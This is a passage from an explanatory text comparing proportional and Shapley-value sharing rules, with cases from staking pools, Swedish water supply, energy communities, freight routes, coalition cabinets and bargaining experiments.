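Splitting has different effects when a member can also spread its size over several coalitions. This is possible in a proof-of-stake blockchain, a shared ledger whose maintainers commit some of its currency, called their stake, and earn rewards. Ethereum, for example, requires a stake of 32 units of its currency to register a validator, a participant that helps maintain the ledger. Platforms such as Rocketpool and Lido let smaller holders pool their stakes to reach that amount. After the operator takes a cut, pools typically divide the rest of the reward in proportion to stake.

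*Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2025) compares this practice with Shapley sharing. In its model, a pool earns a reward of 1 if its total stake is at least h, and nothing otherwise. Some holders are large, though each has less than h, and the rest form an "ocean" of holders so tiny that only their combined stake matters. Every holder chooses a pool, and the outcome is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by moving alone. This is a weaker requirement than a stable partition because it ignores joint moves.

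Blockchain designers usually want many pools, so that a few cannot control the ledger. Kiayias and colleagues measure success by the price of stability, which is the largest possible number of winning pools divided by the number in the best equilibrium. They use the best equilibrium because the worst is always very bad. A single pool containing everyone is an equilibrium, since no holder can reach h alone and so none can gain by leaving.

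Under proportional sharing, the price of stability is 1, meaning that some equilibrium has as many winning pools as possible. One such equilibrium is a division that makes the pools as equal as possible while keeping the largest possible number of winning pools. Suppose a holder with stake s could still gain by moving from a pool with total stake m to one with total stake r. Then s/m is less than s/(r + s), so m − s is greater than r. The old pool would therefore still be larger than r after the holder left, and would still win. The move would make the pools more equal without reducing the number that win, which is impossible because they were already as equal as possible.

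Shapley sharing can lead to fewer pools. Suppose h is 3 and a large holder with a stake of 2 joins tiny holders with a combined stake of k, where k is at most 3. The tiny holders arrive at a steady rate, and the large holder arrives at a random point among them. It completes the winning pool if tiny holders with a combined stake of at least 1 have already arrived, so its share is (k − 1)/k. If the pool's total stake is exactly 3, k is 1 and the large holder gets nothing, because every member is equally necessary and it is only one of countless members. It will therefore stay only in a pool with a larger total stake.

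If k is 2, the large holder gets 0.5, and the tiny holders earn 0.25 per unit of stake. Pools made up only of tiny holders, with a total stake of 4 each, also pay 0.25 per unit, and the large holder would still get 0.5 by joining one, so nobody has a reason to move.

Smaller pools would not be an equilibrium. The tiny holders in the large holder's pool earn 1/k² per unit, so they would earn the same in the other pools only if each of those had a stake of k². The large holder could earn 2/k² by joining one of those pools, so it stays only if its current earnings, (k − 1)/k, are at least 2/k², which requires k to be at least 2. Each of the other pools therefore needs a stake of at least 4, although 3 would be enough to win. As the total stake of the tiny holders grows, the price of stability approaches 4/3.

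Kiayias and colleagues proved that the ratio is at most slightly above 4/3 if every large holder has between h/4 and h and tiny holders have enough stake. Without an ocean of tiny holders, they proved a limit of 2, but only when stakes come in two sizes, 1 and a larger whole number below h, and there are very many holders of size 1. For h = 10 and one large holder, the theorem requires 372 holders of size 1. The highest ratio they found under these conditions is 1.5.

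The choice of formula can matter much more than this. If pools share in proportion to the square of each stake, the price of stability can be (h − 1)/2 or more. With h = 10, one holder with a stake of 9 and 82 holders with stakes of 1 could form nine winning pools, but the best equilibrium has only two.

These results describe the best equilibrium, which holders may not reach. Kiayias and colleagues expect holders to end up at or near it, but leave the question of how pools form to future research.

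### Spreading a stake over several pools

The proportional rule loses some of its advantage when holders can divide their stakes between pools. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when holders use false identities to do this. Suppose h is 10, three holders have 6 each and four holders have 1 each. The best division has two pools, one with two of the large holders (a total of 12) and one with everyone else (a total of 10). Each large holder in the first pool gets 6/12, or 0.5.

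If one of them moves a single unit to the second pool, both pools have a total of 11. It then gets 5/11 from the first pool and 1/11 from the second, or about 0.545 in total. If it moved its whole stake instead, it would have 6 in a pool of 16 and get only 0.375. A holder who moves a small part of its stake barely dilutes the new pool and raises the return on each unit it leaves behind.

In this example, the move does little obvious harm. All 22 units now earn the same, 1/11 each, and the other large holder in the first pool also gains. Members of the second pool earn less than before. The danger for a blockchain is that the same holder may be behind pools that look independent.

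In the example with h = 3, every pool has a total stake of 4, and the large holder gets 0.5 under either rule. Suppose it moves half a unit of stake to a pool of tiny holders. Under proportional sharing, it then gets 1.5/3.5 + 0.5/4.5, or about 0.54. Under Shapley sharing, it gets 0.25 from its old pool and 0.125 from the new one, or 0.375. It loses under Shapley sharing because each unit it withdraws lowers its payoff by 0.5 in its old pool, where it is often decisive, and adds only 0.25 in the new one.

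Kiayias and colleagues proved that no large holder can gain by spreading its stake in any of the equilibria they constructed for Shapley sharing with an ocean. In other arrangements of pools, a large holder can sometimes gain this way. With h = 10, suppose two holders of 6 form one pool and tiny holders with a total stake of 10 form another. Both large holders are necessary to their pool, so each gets 0.5. If one moves a unit to the other pool, it is still necessary to the first and gets another 0.1, for a total of 0.6. Under proportional sharing, the same move would give it only 6/11. These pools are not an equilibrium, since the holder could also get 0.6 by moving its whole stake.

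The proof also assumes that a holder uses only one name in each pool. In the example with h = 3, suppose the large holder stays in its pool but splits into two holders of 1. The tiny holders then complete the winning pool only if both halves arrive before half of the tiny stake does, which happens with probability 1/4, so the two halves together get 0.75 instead of 0.5. The tiny holders' return falls by half, so they would have a reason to leave if they noticed. Under the proportional rule, a holder gains nothing by using a second name in the same pool.

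A designer therefore has to know whether it is easier for members to split within one pool or across several. Proportional sharing is safer if people can invent names within a pool, while Shapley sharing may be safer if each pool can check its own members but cannot see who belongs to the others.

### Does difficulty deter manipulation?

Kiayias and colleagues suggest that another advantage of Shapley sharing is that a profitable split may be hard to find. Under proportional sharing, a newcomer can easily find the best way to spread its stake over existing pools by adding a little at a time, always to the pool where the next bit would earn the most. That is the smallest pool at first, but the return there falls as the newcomer adds more, and larger pools become worth joining before the smallest pool has grown to their size.

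For Shapley sharing, Rey and Rothe (2013) proved in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* that it is PP-complete to decide whether a set of members would gain by merging, or whether a member would gain by splitting into a fixed number of parts. Both problems are therefore as hard as comparing a member's power in two different voting games. In their proof for merging, two members of size 1 play a game built from a list of numbers. The two gain by merging exactly when more subsets of the list add up to one particular total than to the next total up, so deciding whether to merge means comparing two counts that may both be very large.

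Their proof concerns splitting within a single voting game, so it does not directly show that spreading a stake over several pools is hard. And in the ocean model, a short formula gives the large holder's share, so calculating the gain from a second name took one line of arithmetic.

Worst-case hardness is weak protection, because a manipulator has to deal with only one game. It can test each possible split into two with the same shortcuts an honest group would use: dynamic programming for modest whole-number sizes and sampling for larger ones. It only needs to find a split that leaves it better off, even if a better one exists.

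Aziz and colleagues tested whether members could gain by splitting in two, using random voting games with 5 to 24 members. The members' sizes averaged about 200, and the quota could be anything up to their total. For one member in each game, a program tried every way of splitting that member's size into two whole numbers and estimated the resulting Shapley shares by sampling. It found a profitable split in more than 95.5% of the games, not counting gains too small to distinguish from sampling error.

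Fewer than 40% of all the splits were profitable, so a member that split at random would lose more often than gain. That might discourage careless manipulators, but not a member that can use a computer to find the profitable splits. The games may also differ from real voting bodies, whose members are often much less equal in size. Still, the experiment is better evidence about ordinary manipulation than a proof about specially constructed games.

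Aziz and colleagues point out that whoever divides the costs or gains may have more computing power than the members, so shares could be practical to calculate centrally but still hard for a manipulator to predict. Honest members would then have to accept payments they could not check.

Limiting the number of names is more reliable. Countries and towns cannot easily invent new members, and a partnership can require proof of ownership. An anonymous system can set a minimum stake for each name. Rocketpool, for example, requires operators to put at least 8 units of Ethereum's currency into each pool they run, so someone with 32 units can run at most four.

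## What happens when both rules are applied to real cases?

Young and colleagues explained cost sharing with three hypothetical towns before turning to a real problem in the Skåne region of southern Sweden. There, 18 municipalities drew most of their water from local groundwater and two lakes, Ringsjön and Vombsjön. Several of them had formed the Sydvatten Company to plan the region's supply, and in the late 1960s it began designing an 80-kilometre tunnel from a third lake. The tunnel's viability depended on how many more municipalities would join, which depended on what they would have to pay.

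The tunnel would not affect the water supply until the late 1980s, so Young and colleagues studied a smaller project. They worked out what it would cost to use the two lakes and groundwater to supply the extra water that planners in 1970 expected the region to need by 1980.

### Water in southern Sweden

Eighteen municipalities form 262,143 subsets, too many to cost one by one. Young and colleagues combined the municipalities into six groups, based on location, existing pipes and past associations, which left 63 subsets. For each subset, they estimated the cost of pipes, pumps, electricity and treatment under the cheapest arrangement.

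The six groups would pay 108.61 million kronor separately and 83.82 million together. Only six of the 15 possible pairs save anything by cooperating, but the groups around Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund could together supply themselves for 27.26 million instead of 43.87 million. This would save two thirds as much as cooperation among all six. The Helsingborg group owned the Ringsjön system, which had more spare capacity than the Vombsjön system owned by the Malmö group.

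The table gives the bills in millions of kronor, with each group named after one of its members.

| Group | Population (thousands) | Cost alone | By population | By extra demand | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ängelholm | 85.0 | 21.95 | 10.13 | 13.07 | 20.01 | 20.35 |
| Helsingborg | 176.3 | 17.08 | 21.00 | 16.01 | 10.71 | 12.06 |
| Kävlinge | 26.8 | 10.91 | 3.19 | 7.30 | 6.61 | 5.00 |
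| Lund | 69.0 | 15.88 | 8.22 | 6.87 | 10.37 | 8.61 |
| Malmö | 287.3 | 20.81 | 34.22 | 28.48 | 16.94 | 18.32 |
| Trelleborg | 59.5 | 21.98 | 7.07 | 12.08 | 19.18 | 19.49 |

If the costs are divided by population, Malmö pays 13.4 million more than it would alone, and Helsingborg pays 3.9 million more. If they are divided by extra demand, only Malmö pays more than it would alone, by 7.7 million. Malmö pays less under the second measure because it has 41% of the people but only 34% of the expected growth in demand.

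Young and colleagues objected that any single measure of this kind leaves out what the members could do without the project. Ängelholm and Trelleborg are far from the lakes and expensive to reach. Adding Ängelholm to the other five groups costs 17.36 million, but it would pay only 10.13 million if costs were divided by population, or 13.07 million if they were divided by demand, and the others would pay the rest.

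The Shapley value charges each participant less than it would pay alone. But Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund would together pay 27.69 million kronor, 430,000 more than if they left as a group. Young and colleagues counted this against the Shapley value, since other divisions give no group a reason to leave. The defect is small compared with those of the proportional divisions. The Shapley value overcharges only this one of the 62 possible groups smaller than the whole, while division by population overcharges 22 and division by demand overcharges 18. Division by population would charge the same three over 5 million kronor too much.

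The last column uses a third rule, the nucleolus. Among the divisions that leave no member worse off than it would be alone, it picks the one in which the subset that gains least from staying in the coalition gains as much as possible, then does the same for the next smallest gain, and so on. The result is always in the core unless the core is empty. Under this rule, Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund together pay 25.67 million, well below their cost as a separate group.

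Young and colleagues also tested what happens if the joint system costs 4 million kronor more than planned. The Shapley value adds about 670,000 kronor to every bill, so Kävlinge pays as much of the overrun as Malmö, which has more than ten times as many people. They asked why members with such different stakes should share an unexpected cost equally. Dividing by population would add 160,000 kronor to Kävlinge's bill and 1.64 million to Malmö's. The nucleolus does worse than either, because it lowers Kävlinge's bill by 490,000 kronor even though the project costs more.

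The objection to the Shapley value depends on the assumption that only the joint system's cost rises. Young and colleagues defended this assumption by pointing out that members give up their alternatives once they have agreed to the project. But if pipes cost more than expected everywhere, the estimates for smaller groups would also have been too low, and recalculating with the higher prices would not generally add the same amount to every bill.

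The actual Swedish project still divided its costs by population. This did not surprise Young and colleagues, because the more sophisticated rules need demand forecasts and detailed cost estimates, which may be unreliable or missing for such a long-term investment. They had written in their original 1980 report that there was too little information to adopt a fairer method. By then, rising costs and slower growth in demand had already raised doubts about the population rule. The bills that Young and colleagues calculated are for the smaller system, not the tunnel, so they don't show that Malmö actually overpaid.

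### Forecast errors in Amsterdam

Population has little to do with what it costs to bring water to a town. A proportional rule should work better if it measures size by something closer to what produces the gain. *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (González-Rueda, Núñez Lugilde and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on ten Amsterdam households over one day.

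The households both used and produced electricity. Each committed a day ahead to supply a certain amount to the others, or take it from them, at an internal price. A household's deviation is the difference between what it actually supplied or took and this commitment. On its own, a household would have to buy any shortfall from a retailer at a high price and sell any surplus at a low one. If one household has a surplus while another has a shortfall, they can offset the two and keep the difference between those prices.

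If all the deviations have the same sign, none of them offset each other. Every group then earns what its members would earn separately, and all three rules give each household that amount.

When some households have surpluses and others have shortfalls, the proportional rule depends on whether the community as a whole has a surplus or a shortfall. If it has a surplus, households with shortfalls buy everything they need at the internal price. Households with surpluses divide the community's net surplus among themselves in proportion to their own surpluses. Each sells its share of the net surplus to the retailer and the rest of its own surplus at the internal price. No household does worse than it would alone, because the internal price is never above the retailer's selling price or below its buying price.

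In period 20, the surpluses came to 4.59 units and the shortfalls to 3.20. The retailer sold electricity at 10.95 per unit and bought it at 4.45, so each unit of surplus that offset a shortfall gained the households 6.50, for a total of about 20.8. The table shows each household's gain compared with settling alone.

| Household | Deviation | Proportional rule | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
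| 1 | −0.58 | 0 | 2.24 | 3.78 |
| 2 | −1.84 | 0 | 7.27 | 11.97 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 7.25 | 2.66 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.77 | 0 | 2.92 | 4.99 |
| 7 | 2.33 | 10.58 | 4.43 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 2.39 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Other four | −0.01 to 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The proportional rule gives the whole gain to the households with surpluses, because the internal price in that period was 10.95, the same price that households with shortfalls would have paid the retailer. If the internal price had been halfway between the retailer's two prices, each side would have received half of the gain. The community had set the price the day before, when nobody knew who would have a surplus.

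The nucleolus does almost the opposite. Surpluses were plentiful in this period, like left gloves in Shapley's market, so households with shortfalls could choose among several partners. Households 2 and 7 could gain 11.96 on their own by offsetting all of household 2's shortfall. Households 1, 5 and 9 could offset their shortfalls against household 4's surplus and gain 8.84. Together, these two groups could gain the whole 20.8, so any division in the core gives nothing to households 3, 8 and 10, which also had surpluses.

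Neither of the other rules gives a core allocation in this period. Households 2 and 7 together get 10.58 under the proportional rule and 11.70 under the Shapley value, both less than the 11.96 a core allocation must give them. The Shapley value comes closer because it gives the shortfall side about 60% of the gain and the surplus side 40%.

Over the whole day, the three rules produced the following results in periods with mixed deviations.

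| Result | Proportional rule | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a household gained something | 71% | 99.6% | 30% |
| Average Gini coefficient of the gains | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Coalitions that received at least their own worth | 68% | about 80% | 100% |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone gains the same amount to nearly 1 if one member of a large group gets everything. The Shapley value had the lowest coefficient in every period where there was a gain to divide. An equal split would have had a coefficient of 0, and it doesn't require calculating marginal contributions. A low coefficient is evidence of fairness only if the gains ought to be roughly equal, and households with very different deviations may not think they should be.

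The 80% figure also makes the Shapley value look more stable than it is. Its division was outside the core in every mixed period, since at least one coalition always received less than it could earn on its own. The percentages don't show how much each coalition would gain by leaving, though, and in the example of households 2 and 7 the gain was only 0.26 under the Shapley value.

Households are also unlikely to leave because of one bad period. González-Rueda and colleagues note that members are bound to the community for the day and that the danger is losing them in the long term. A coalition that gets too little in the morning may get more than enough in the evening. One day's data from ten households cannot show whether such differences even out.

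### A year of Danish bills

Eriksen and Kazempour (2026), in *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation*, studied a similar problem for 19 Danish electricity consumers over all of 2024. The consumers bought part of their power from the same solar plant through a supplier, which forecast how much each would need from the market. The supplier pays a penalty when the pool's forecast error adds to an imbalance in the national system, and nothing when the error helps to correct one. Pooling the consumers' errors reduced these costs by 10%, to €179,981.

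Dividing this bill in proportion to consumption charged some consumers more than twice what they would have paid alone. One consumer used more electricity than all the others combined. Its errors were also large and often decided the direction of the pool's error, so it paid too little. The worst-treated group could have saved €32,486 by leaving, more than the roughly €20,000 that the whole pool saved.

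The Amsterdam rule is also proportional, but it never charges a household more than it would pay alone. It divides the cost by deviation, and deviations cause the cost, whereas a consumer can use a lot of electricity and still be easy to forecast. The Danish result is therefore evidence against using consumption to measure size, not against proportional division in general.

The Shapley value was in the core for the year of Danish data, although this type of game doesn't guarantee it. The result fits the idea that gains and losses from single periods even out. But one group of consumers would have lost only €3.20 by leaving, so slightly different data could have put the division outside the core.

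Eriksen and Kazempour also tested a rule that settles every consumer's error at the price the whole pool faces in that hour. In Amsterdam's period 20, the community was selling its surplus at 4.45. Under this rule, household 2 would gain 6.50 on each of its 1.84 units of shortfall, or 11.96 in total, almost exactly what the nucleolus gives it. This rule is also proportional, because every unit of shortfall earns the same gain. The resulting division is in the core because no group can offset more than its own shortfalls, and its members already receive the full 6.50 for each of those units.

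This rule needs only the pool's total, while the Shapley value and the nucleolus need the cost of every group that 19 consumers can form, or 524,287 costs. A computer can calculate them here because a formula gives each cost. The simpler rule's drawback is that households with surpluses gain nothing in period 20 but receive the entire gain in any period when the community has an overall shortfall. Some members may prefer the Shapley value because it spreads the gain more evenly, even if it gives a few groups a small reason to leave.

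### Delivery routes

Freight companies can also save money by cooperating. *Cost allocation in collaborative forest transportation* (Frisk, Göthe-Lundgren and colleagues, 2010) found that forest companies could save about 5% by planning their own transport better, and about another 9% by collaborating. The 9% is a joint saving, so the companies have to agree on how to divide it.

An example from Aziz and colleagues shows how much the bills can differ between the two rules. A truck already serves a shop 100 kilometres from its depot, and a new customer opens 5 kilometres farther along the same road. Adding the new customer lengthens the round trip from 200 kilometres to 210. Serving only the new customer would also take 210. Suppose the existing shop orders nine pallets and the new one orders one.

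| Rule | Existing shop | New shop |
|---|---|---|
| Extra distance only | 200 | 10 |
| In proportion to pallets | 189 | 21 |
| In proportion to stand-alone distance | 102.4 | 107.6 |
| Shapley value | 100 | 110 |

All four divisions are in the core, because neither shop pays more than it would cost to serve that shop alone. The core therefore can't be used to choose among them, even though the new shop's bill ranges from 10 to 110. Aziz and colleagues reject the first division as unfair because the existing shop would still pay for the whole original trip. They add that the Shapley value gives existing customers a reason to find new ones nearby. Here the Shapley value would halve the existing shop's bill. Division by pallets would reduce it by only 11, but by 179 if the new shop ordered nine pallets and the existing shop ordered one.

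Because exact Shapley bills are impractical to compute for longer routes, Aziz and colleagues tried six formulas that are quicker to compute on simulated routes and on real ones from Auckland, Canberra and Sydney. Three of the formulas came close to the Shapley value and ranked the stops well from cheapest to most expensive. A ranking may be all a company needs to decide which contracts to renegotiate. The tests used the Shapley value as the correct answer, so they don't show whether the Shapley value itself is fair to customers.

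### Choices behind the numbers

Young and colleagues admit that "the definition of the cost function is always somewhat arbitrary in practice". In Skåne, the most important choice was to assign each lake's supply system to the group that owned it. Malmö's stand-alone cost is low because it can use Vombsjön, and Helsingborg's Shapley bill is low partly because others need Ringsjön. Someone who thinks the lakes belong to the whole region would reject these costs, and therefore the finding that population shares overcharge the two cities.

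The project costs 119 kronor per person everywhere if its cost is divided by population. Under the Shapley value, it costs 59 kronor per person in the Malmö group and 322 in the Trelleborg group. Division by population treats water as a service that should cost everyone the same, while the Shapley value reflects the cost of reaching each place. Better estimates would not settle which of these views of a public water supply is right.

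Young and colleagues also chose to combine 18 municipalities into six groups. Like any merger, this doesn't change the totals under division by population, but they warn that the other methods might have given different results if they had treated each municipality separately.

Even the arithmetic in such a table can be hard to get right. The table lists the cost of supplying everyone except Kävlinge as 83.00 million kronor. It also shows that Ängelholm, Helsingborg and Lund could build one system for 43.22 million while Malmö and Trelleborg built another for 39.41 million, a total of 82.63 million. Each entry is supposed to be the cheapest option, so 83.00 must be too high. Lowering it to 82.63 million would raise Kävlinge's Shapley bill by about 60,000 kronor and reduce each of the others by about 12,000. The error hardly matters here, but a member would have to compare the costs of several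 groups to find it.

Planners often disagree about whether a local expense, such as a pumping station, belongs in the joint account. This choice affects Shapley shares less than proportional ones. If Kävlinge put 2 million kronor of its own local costs into the account, its Shapley bill would rise by exactly 2 million. Under division by population, it would pay only about 76,000 kronor of that, and the other groups would pay the rest. Aziz and colleagues prove that the Shapley value has the same property for parking and loading fees at a delivery stop. Members therefore have more reason to argue about what counts as a joint cost under a proportional rule.

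Cases like these can show that a rule charges a town more than the estimated cost of acting alone, or gives a group of households less than it could earn on its own. Calling either result unfair requires a further argument about who owns the lake or why a household deserves to profit from a bad forecast. In period 20 of the Amsterdam case, household 2 supplied 1.84 units less than it had promised and received the largest gain under both the Shapley value and the nucleolus. A household that kept exactly to its schedule would have gained nothing under any of the three rules.

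Young and colleagues proposed testing a division more directly, by whether the people who pay agree to it in principle. The Swedish project's population rule had passed that test, at least for a time, even though it can charge members more than they would pay alone.

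## Which rule do groups use, and which do people judge fair?

The Swedish municipalities may have accepted division by population because they thought it fair, or because they lacked better figures and wanted the water. The common claim that groups prefer proportional shares is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that groups use proportional shares in practice, that people accept them when their own money is at stake, or that people with nothing to gain consider them fair.

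### Seats and cabinet posts

Most of the evidence on which rule groups use comes from coalition governments, where several parties govern together and divide the ministries among themselves. In 1961, the sociologist William Gamson suggested that coalition members expect one another to demand shares in proportion to the resources they bring. Eric Browne and Mark Franklin tested this in 1973 on European cabinets, using seats in parliament as the measure of resources, and found that parties received ministries in close proportion to their seats. Political scientists now call this pattern Gamson's law.

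Counting ministries gives finance and sport equal weight. Warwick and Druckman (2006), in *The portfolio allocation paradox*, therefore used a survey of experts in 14 Western European countries to measure how important each post was. Like Browne and Franklin, they found that small parties tend to get somewhat more than a share proportional to their seats.

Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, examined 910 parties in 308 governments across 16 parliamentary democracies. The usual statistical method fits a straight line to such data, and here the line is approximately

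share of posts = 0.07 + 0.80 × share of the coalition's seats.

If posts were exactly proportional to seats, the line would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 instead of 0.07 and 0.80. The line accounts for about 90% of the variation in posts, a very close fit for political data. It predicts that a party with 70% of the coalition's seats gets 63% of the posts, while a party with 10% of the seats gets 15%. The extra share that small parties get is called the small-party bonus.

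A straight line's predictions need not add up to the whole cabinet. In a coalition of two parties, they add up to 94%. Martin and Vanberg replaced the line with a model of the ratios between parties' shares, whose predictions always add up to 100%. On average, their estimate amounts to dividing posts in proportion to seats raised to the power 0.71. A power of 1 would give proportional shares and a power of 0 equal shares.

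Suppose three parties have 45, 45 and 9 seats, and one of the large parties governs with the small one. Any two parties have a majority, so the Shapley–Shubik index gives all three the same power. Neither governing party has a majority alone, so the Shapley value splits the government's posts equally between them.

| Basis for dividing the posts | Party with 45 seats | Party with 9 seats |
|---|---|---|
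| In proportion to seats | 83% | 17% |
| Straight line | 74% | 20% |
| Martin and Vanberg's average estimate | 76% | 24% |
| Shapley value within the government | 50% | 50% |

The larger party has five times as many seats as its partner and would get about three times as many posts. Parties' shares of posts in real cabinets are therefore much closer to their shares of seats than to their shares of voting power, but they deviate from seat shares toward voting power.

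Governments also differ more than the older method could detect. Martin and Vanberg estimated a separate slope for each government and converted it to the scale of the straight line. The slope was significantly below 0.80 in 148 of the 308 governments and significantly above it in 17. In Bocconi University's account of the study, Martin says that Gamson was not wrong but had found "a tendency", which depends on context.

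### Why the pattern puzzles bargaining theorists

The party with 9 seats could bring down the government as easily as its partner, and it could threaten to join the other large party instead. Standard bargaining models therefore predict that it will get much more than a quarter of the posts. Many also predict that the party leading the negotiations will gain from doing so, but cabinets show little sign of this.

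The choice of partners is also puzzling. If parties want as many posts as possible and divide them in proportion to seats, each should seek the majority coalition with the fewest seats, because that maximizes its share of the coalition's seats. *Gamson's law and hedonic games* (Le Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber, 2007) proves that only such coalitions are stable. This is a special case of the earlier result that proportional sharing makes all members rank coalitions in the same order.

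With three parties of different sizes, none of which has a majority, the two smallest should govern. With more parties, the smallest may be left out. If four parties have 40%, 27%, 25% and 8% of the seats, the only stable government consists of the second and third, which together have 52%. But Cutler and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems* that real governments are not generally the smallest possible majorities. Parties presumably care about policy as well as posts, and Le Breton and colleagues suggest adding policy to the model.

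They also found that stability can disappear if a group measures size in several ways and averages the resulting shares. In their example, any two of three members can win a prize, and the members hold the following percentages of three resources.

| Member | First resource | Second resource | Third resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 35 | 40 |

If a pair divides a third of the prize in proportion to each of three resources, member 1 gets 50.04% with member 2 but 49.96% with member 3. By the same calculation, member 2 prefers member 3, and member 3 prefers member 1, so one member of every pair would rather leave. Dividing the whole prize in proportion to each member's total resources avoids this cycle. Differences this small would hardly break up a real government, but a compromise between several measures of size doesn't rule out such cycles,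 as a single measure does.

Political scientists have offered several explanations for why posts follow seats anyway. *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law* (Cox, 2021) assumes that nobody has a built-in advantage in the negotiations, and that everyone who could deprive the coalition of its majority takes part, including people within parties. The model predicts nearly proportional shares with a bonus for small parties. If every member of parliament has some bargaining power, treating members equally gives more to parties with more members. The two rules gave the same result for a similar reason in the earlier example, once each pallet belonged to a separate person.

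Carroll and Cox (2007), in *The Logic of Gamson's Law*, consider parties that form a pact before an election. How much each party invests in the campaign depends on the posts it expects to receive, so the partners have a reason to commit to a rule early. A proportional rule rewards each party for winning more seats.

In earlier work, Martin and Vanberg argued that the most visible parts of a coalition agreement often misrepresent each party's influence on the agreement as a whole. Voters can count ministries more easily than they can see policy concessions. A party might accept fewer posts than its bargaining power could win and take the rest in policy. The division of posts alone would then be misleading evidence of how the parties divided the gains.

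### Bargaining for money in the laboratory

Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004), in *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, tested whether people divide money in proportion to their votes when there are no parties, voters or policies. In one experiment, three players with 45, 45 and 9 votes divided $30. The computer picked one player's proposal at random, and all three voted on it. If it failed to get a majority, they started again.

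Proposers with 45 votes kept roughly half the money, about as much as proposers did when all three players had equal votes. According to Gamson's law, they should have chosen the partner with 9 votes and kept 83%. The leading theory of this game, by David Baron and John Ferejohn, predicts that proposers keep two thirds regardless of their votes. Asking for two thirds did not increase proposers' earnings, because potential partners voted down such proposals too often.

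In a second experiment, three players with 2, 2 and 1 votes divided $50. They stated demands in turn until two or more players who together held a majority had made demands that added up to $50 or less. Gamson's law predicts that a player with two votes will join the player with one vote and take two thirds of the money. Morelli's theory for this game predicts that any two players who join together will take half each.

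When players kept everything they won, those with one vote got about half, as Morelli's theory predicts. Fréchette and colleagues then gave proportional division a better chance with a version in which players with two votes took home only half of their winnings, as if sharing the money with a colleague. A two-vote player now needed two-thirds of the money to take home as much as a one-vote partner. One-vote players' shares fell at first, to about 42% on average, but rose towards half as players gained experience. In the last five rounds with experienced players, no one-vote player in a winning pair received a share closer to Gamson's prediction than to an equal split.

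The experiments also give reason for caution about the high correlations between seats and posts in real cabinets, because a close fit can appear even when people don't bargain as Gamson's law predicts. When Fréchette and colleagues ran the usual kind of regression on their own data, it favoured Gamson's law over Morelli's theory, but the results favoured Morelli's theory once they also accounted for whom the law expects players to choose as partners.

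These players had no party members to satisfy and would not meet again as a group. Their behaviour makes it less likely that the pattern in cabinets arises because people naturally divide by votes whenever they have unequal numbers of them, though it does not refute the pattern itself.

Bargaining power, too, only partly determined the shares. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024), three people negotiated without a fixed procedure. Players with more bargaining power earned more only when they could credibly threaten to form a smaller coalition that left someone out. Even then, the payoffs were more equal than the nucleolus predicts, which Lu and Stancsics attribute to concern for fairness.

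### Joint costs in firms and public works

Accountants often have to divide costs that can't be traced to a single department or product. *Fairness in Cost Allocations* (Sachin Banker, Rajiv Banker and colleagues, 2024) describes proportional division as the prevalent method in accounting practice. Firms usually divide a shared cost in proportion to a cost driver, a convenient quantity that they think reflects use of the resource, such as the number of days each department uses it. Tracking all actual use would often cost too much.

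This is accounting researchers' description of common practice, not a count of firms, so it doesn't show how often firms consider and reject other rules, or whether managers think the shares are fair. A company can impose an allocation on its departments without the agreement that independent partners would need.

Public engineers developed a more elaborate method. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, trace it to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US agency that had to divide the costs of its dam systems in the 1930s. A later version, the separable costs–remaining benefits method, became common among water engineers. It has two steps:

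- Each member pays its separable cost, the amount it adds to the total by joining last.
- The members divide the remaining cost in proportion to what each could still gain. This is its stand-alone cost, or the benefit it gets from the project if that is lower, minus its separable cost.

For the truck in the earlier examples, the separable costs are 30, 20 and 10, which leaves the fixed fee of 60 to divide. If the trip is worth at least the stand-alone cost to each member, the remaining benefits are 90 − 30, 80 − 20 and 70 − 10, or 60 each, so each member pays 20 of the fee. The final bills are 50, 40 and 30, the same as the Shapley shares.

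In the runway example, only the largest user has a separable cost, which is 42. The remaining benefits are 12, 18 and 18, and dividing the other 18 of the cost in that proportion gives the following result.

| Method | Smallest user | Middle user | Largest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to stand-alone cost | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| Separable costs–remaining benefits | 4.50 | 6.75 | 48.75 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 7 | 49 |

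The engineers' method is partly proportional, but its bills are much closer to the Shapley value here than to simple proportional shares. For 18 municipalities, it needs at most 37 costs: the total, the cost of serving each municipality alone, and the cost of serving everyone except that municipality. The Shapley value needs 262,143. The engineers would also have to estimate benefits. Tijs and Driessen note that the method can give groups of intermediate size a reason to leave, because it ignores what they could do on their own.

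Its use shows that real projects can apply rules other than proportional division by a single measure. Some groups accept extra work to account for what each member adds, as long as they don't have to estimate the cost of every possible coalition.

### Accepting or refusing a share of savings

Banker and colleagues also compared proportional and equal division directly, using a version of the ultimatum game. In the ordinary game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, both get nothing. Although any positive offer is better than nothing, people reject offers below 30% of the sum about 40% to 60% of the time.

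In the modified game, two people faced costs of different sizes and could save money only if both agreed to cooperate. Both knew what each contributed. Suppose their separate costs are 75 and 25, and cooperation saves 40. The Shapley value gives each person 20 of the saving, while division in proportion to cost gives them 30 and 10. Banker and colleagues tested both kinds of split and found the proportional one more acceptable. Many people would reject a quarter share in the ordinary game, but it can evidently seem reasonable to people who contributed a quarter of the costs.

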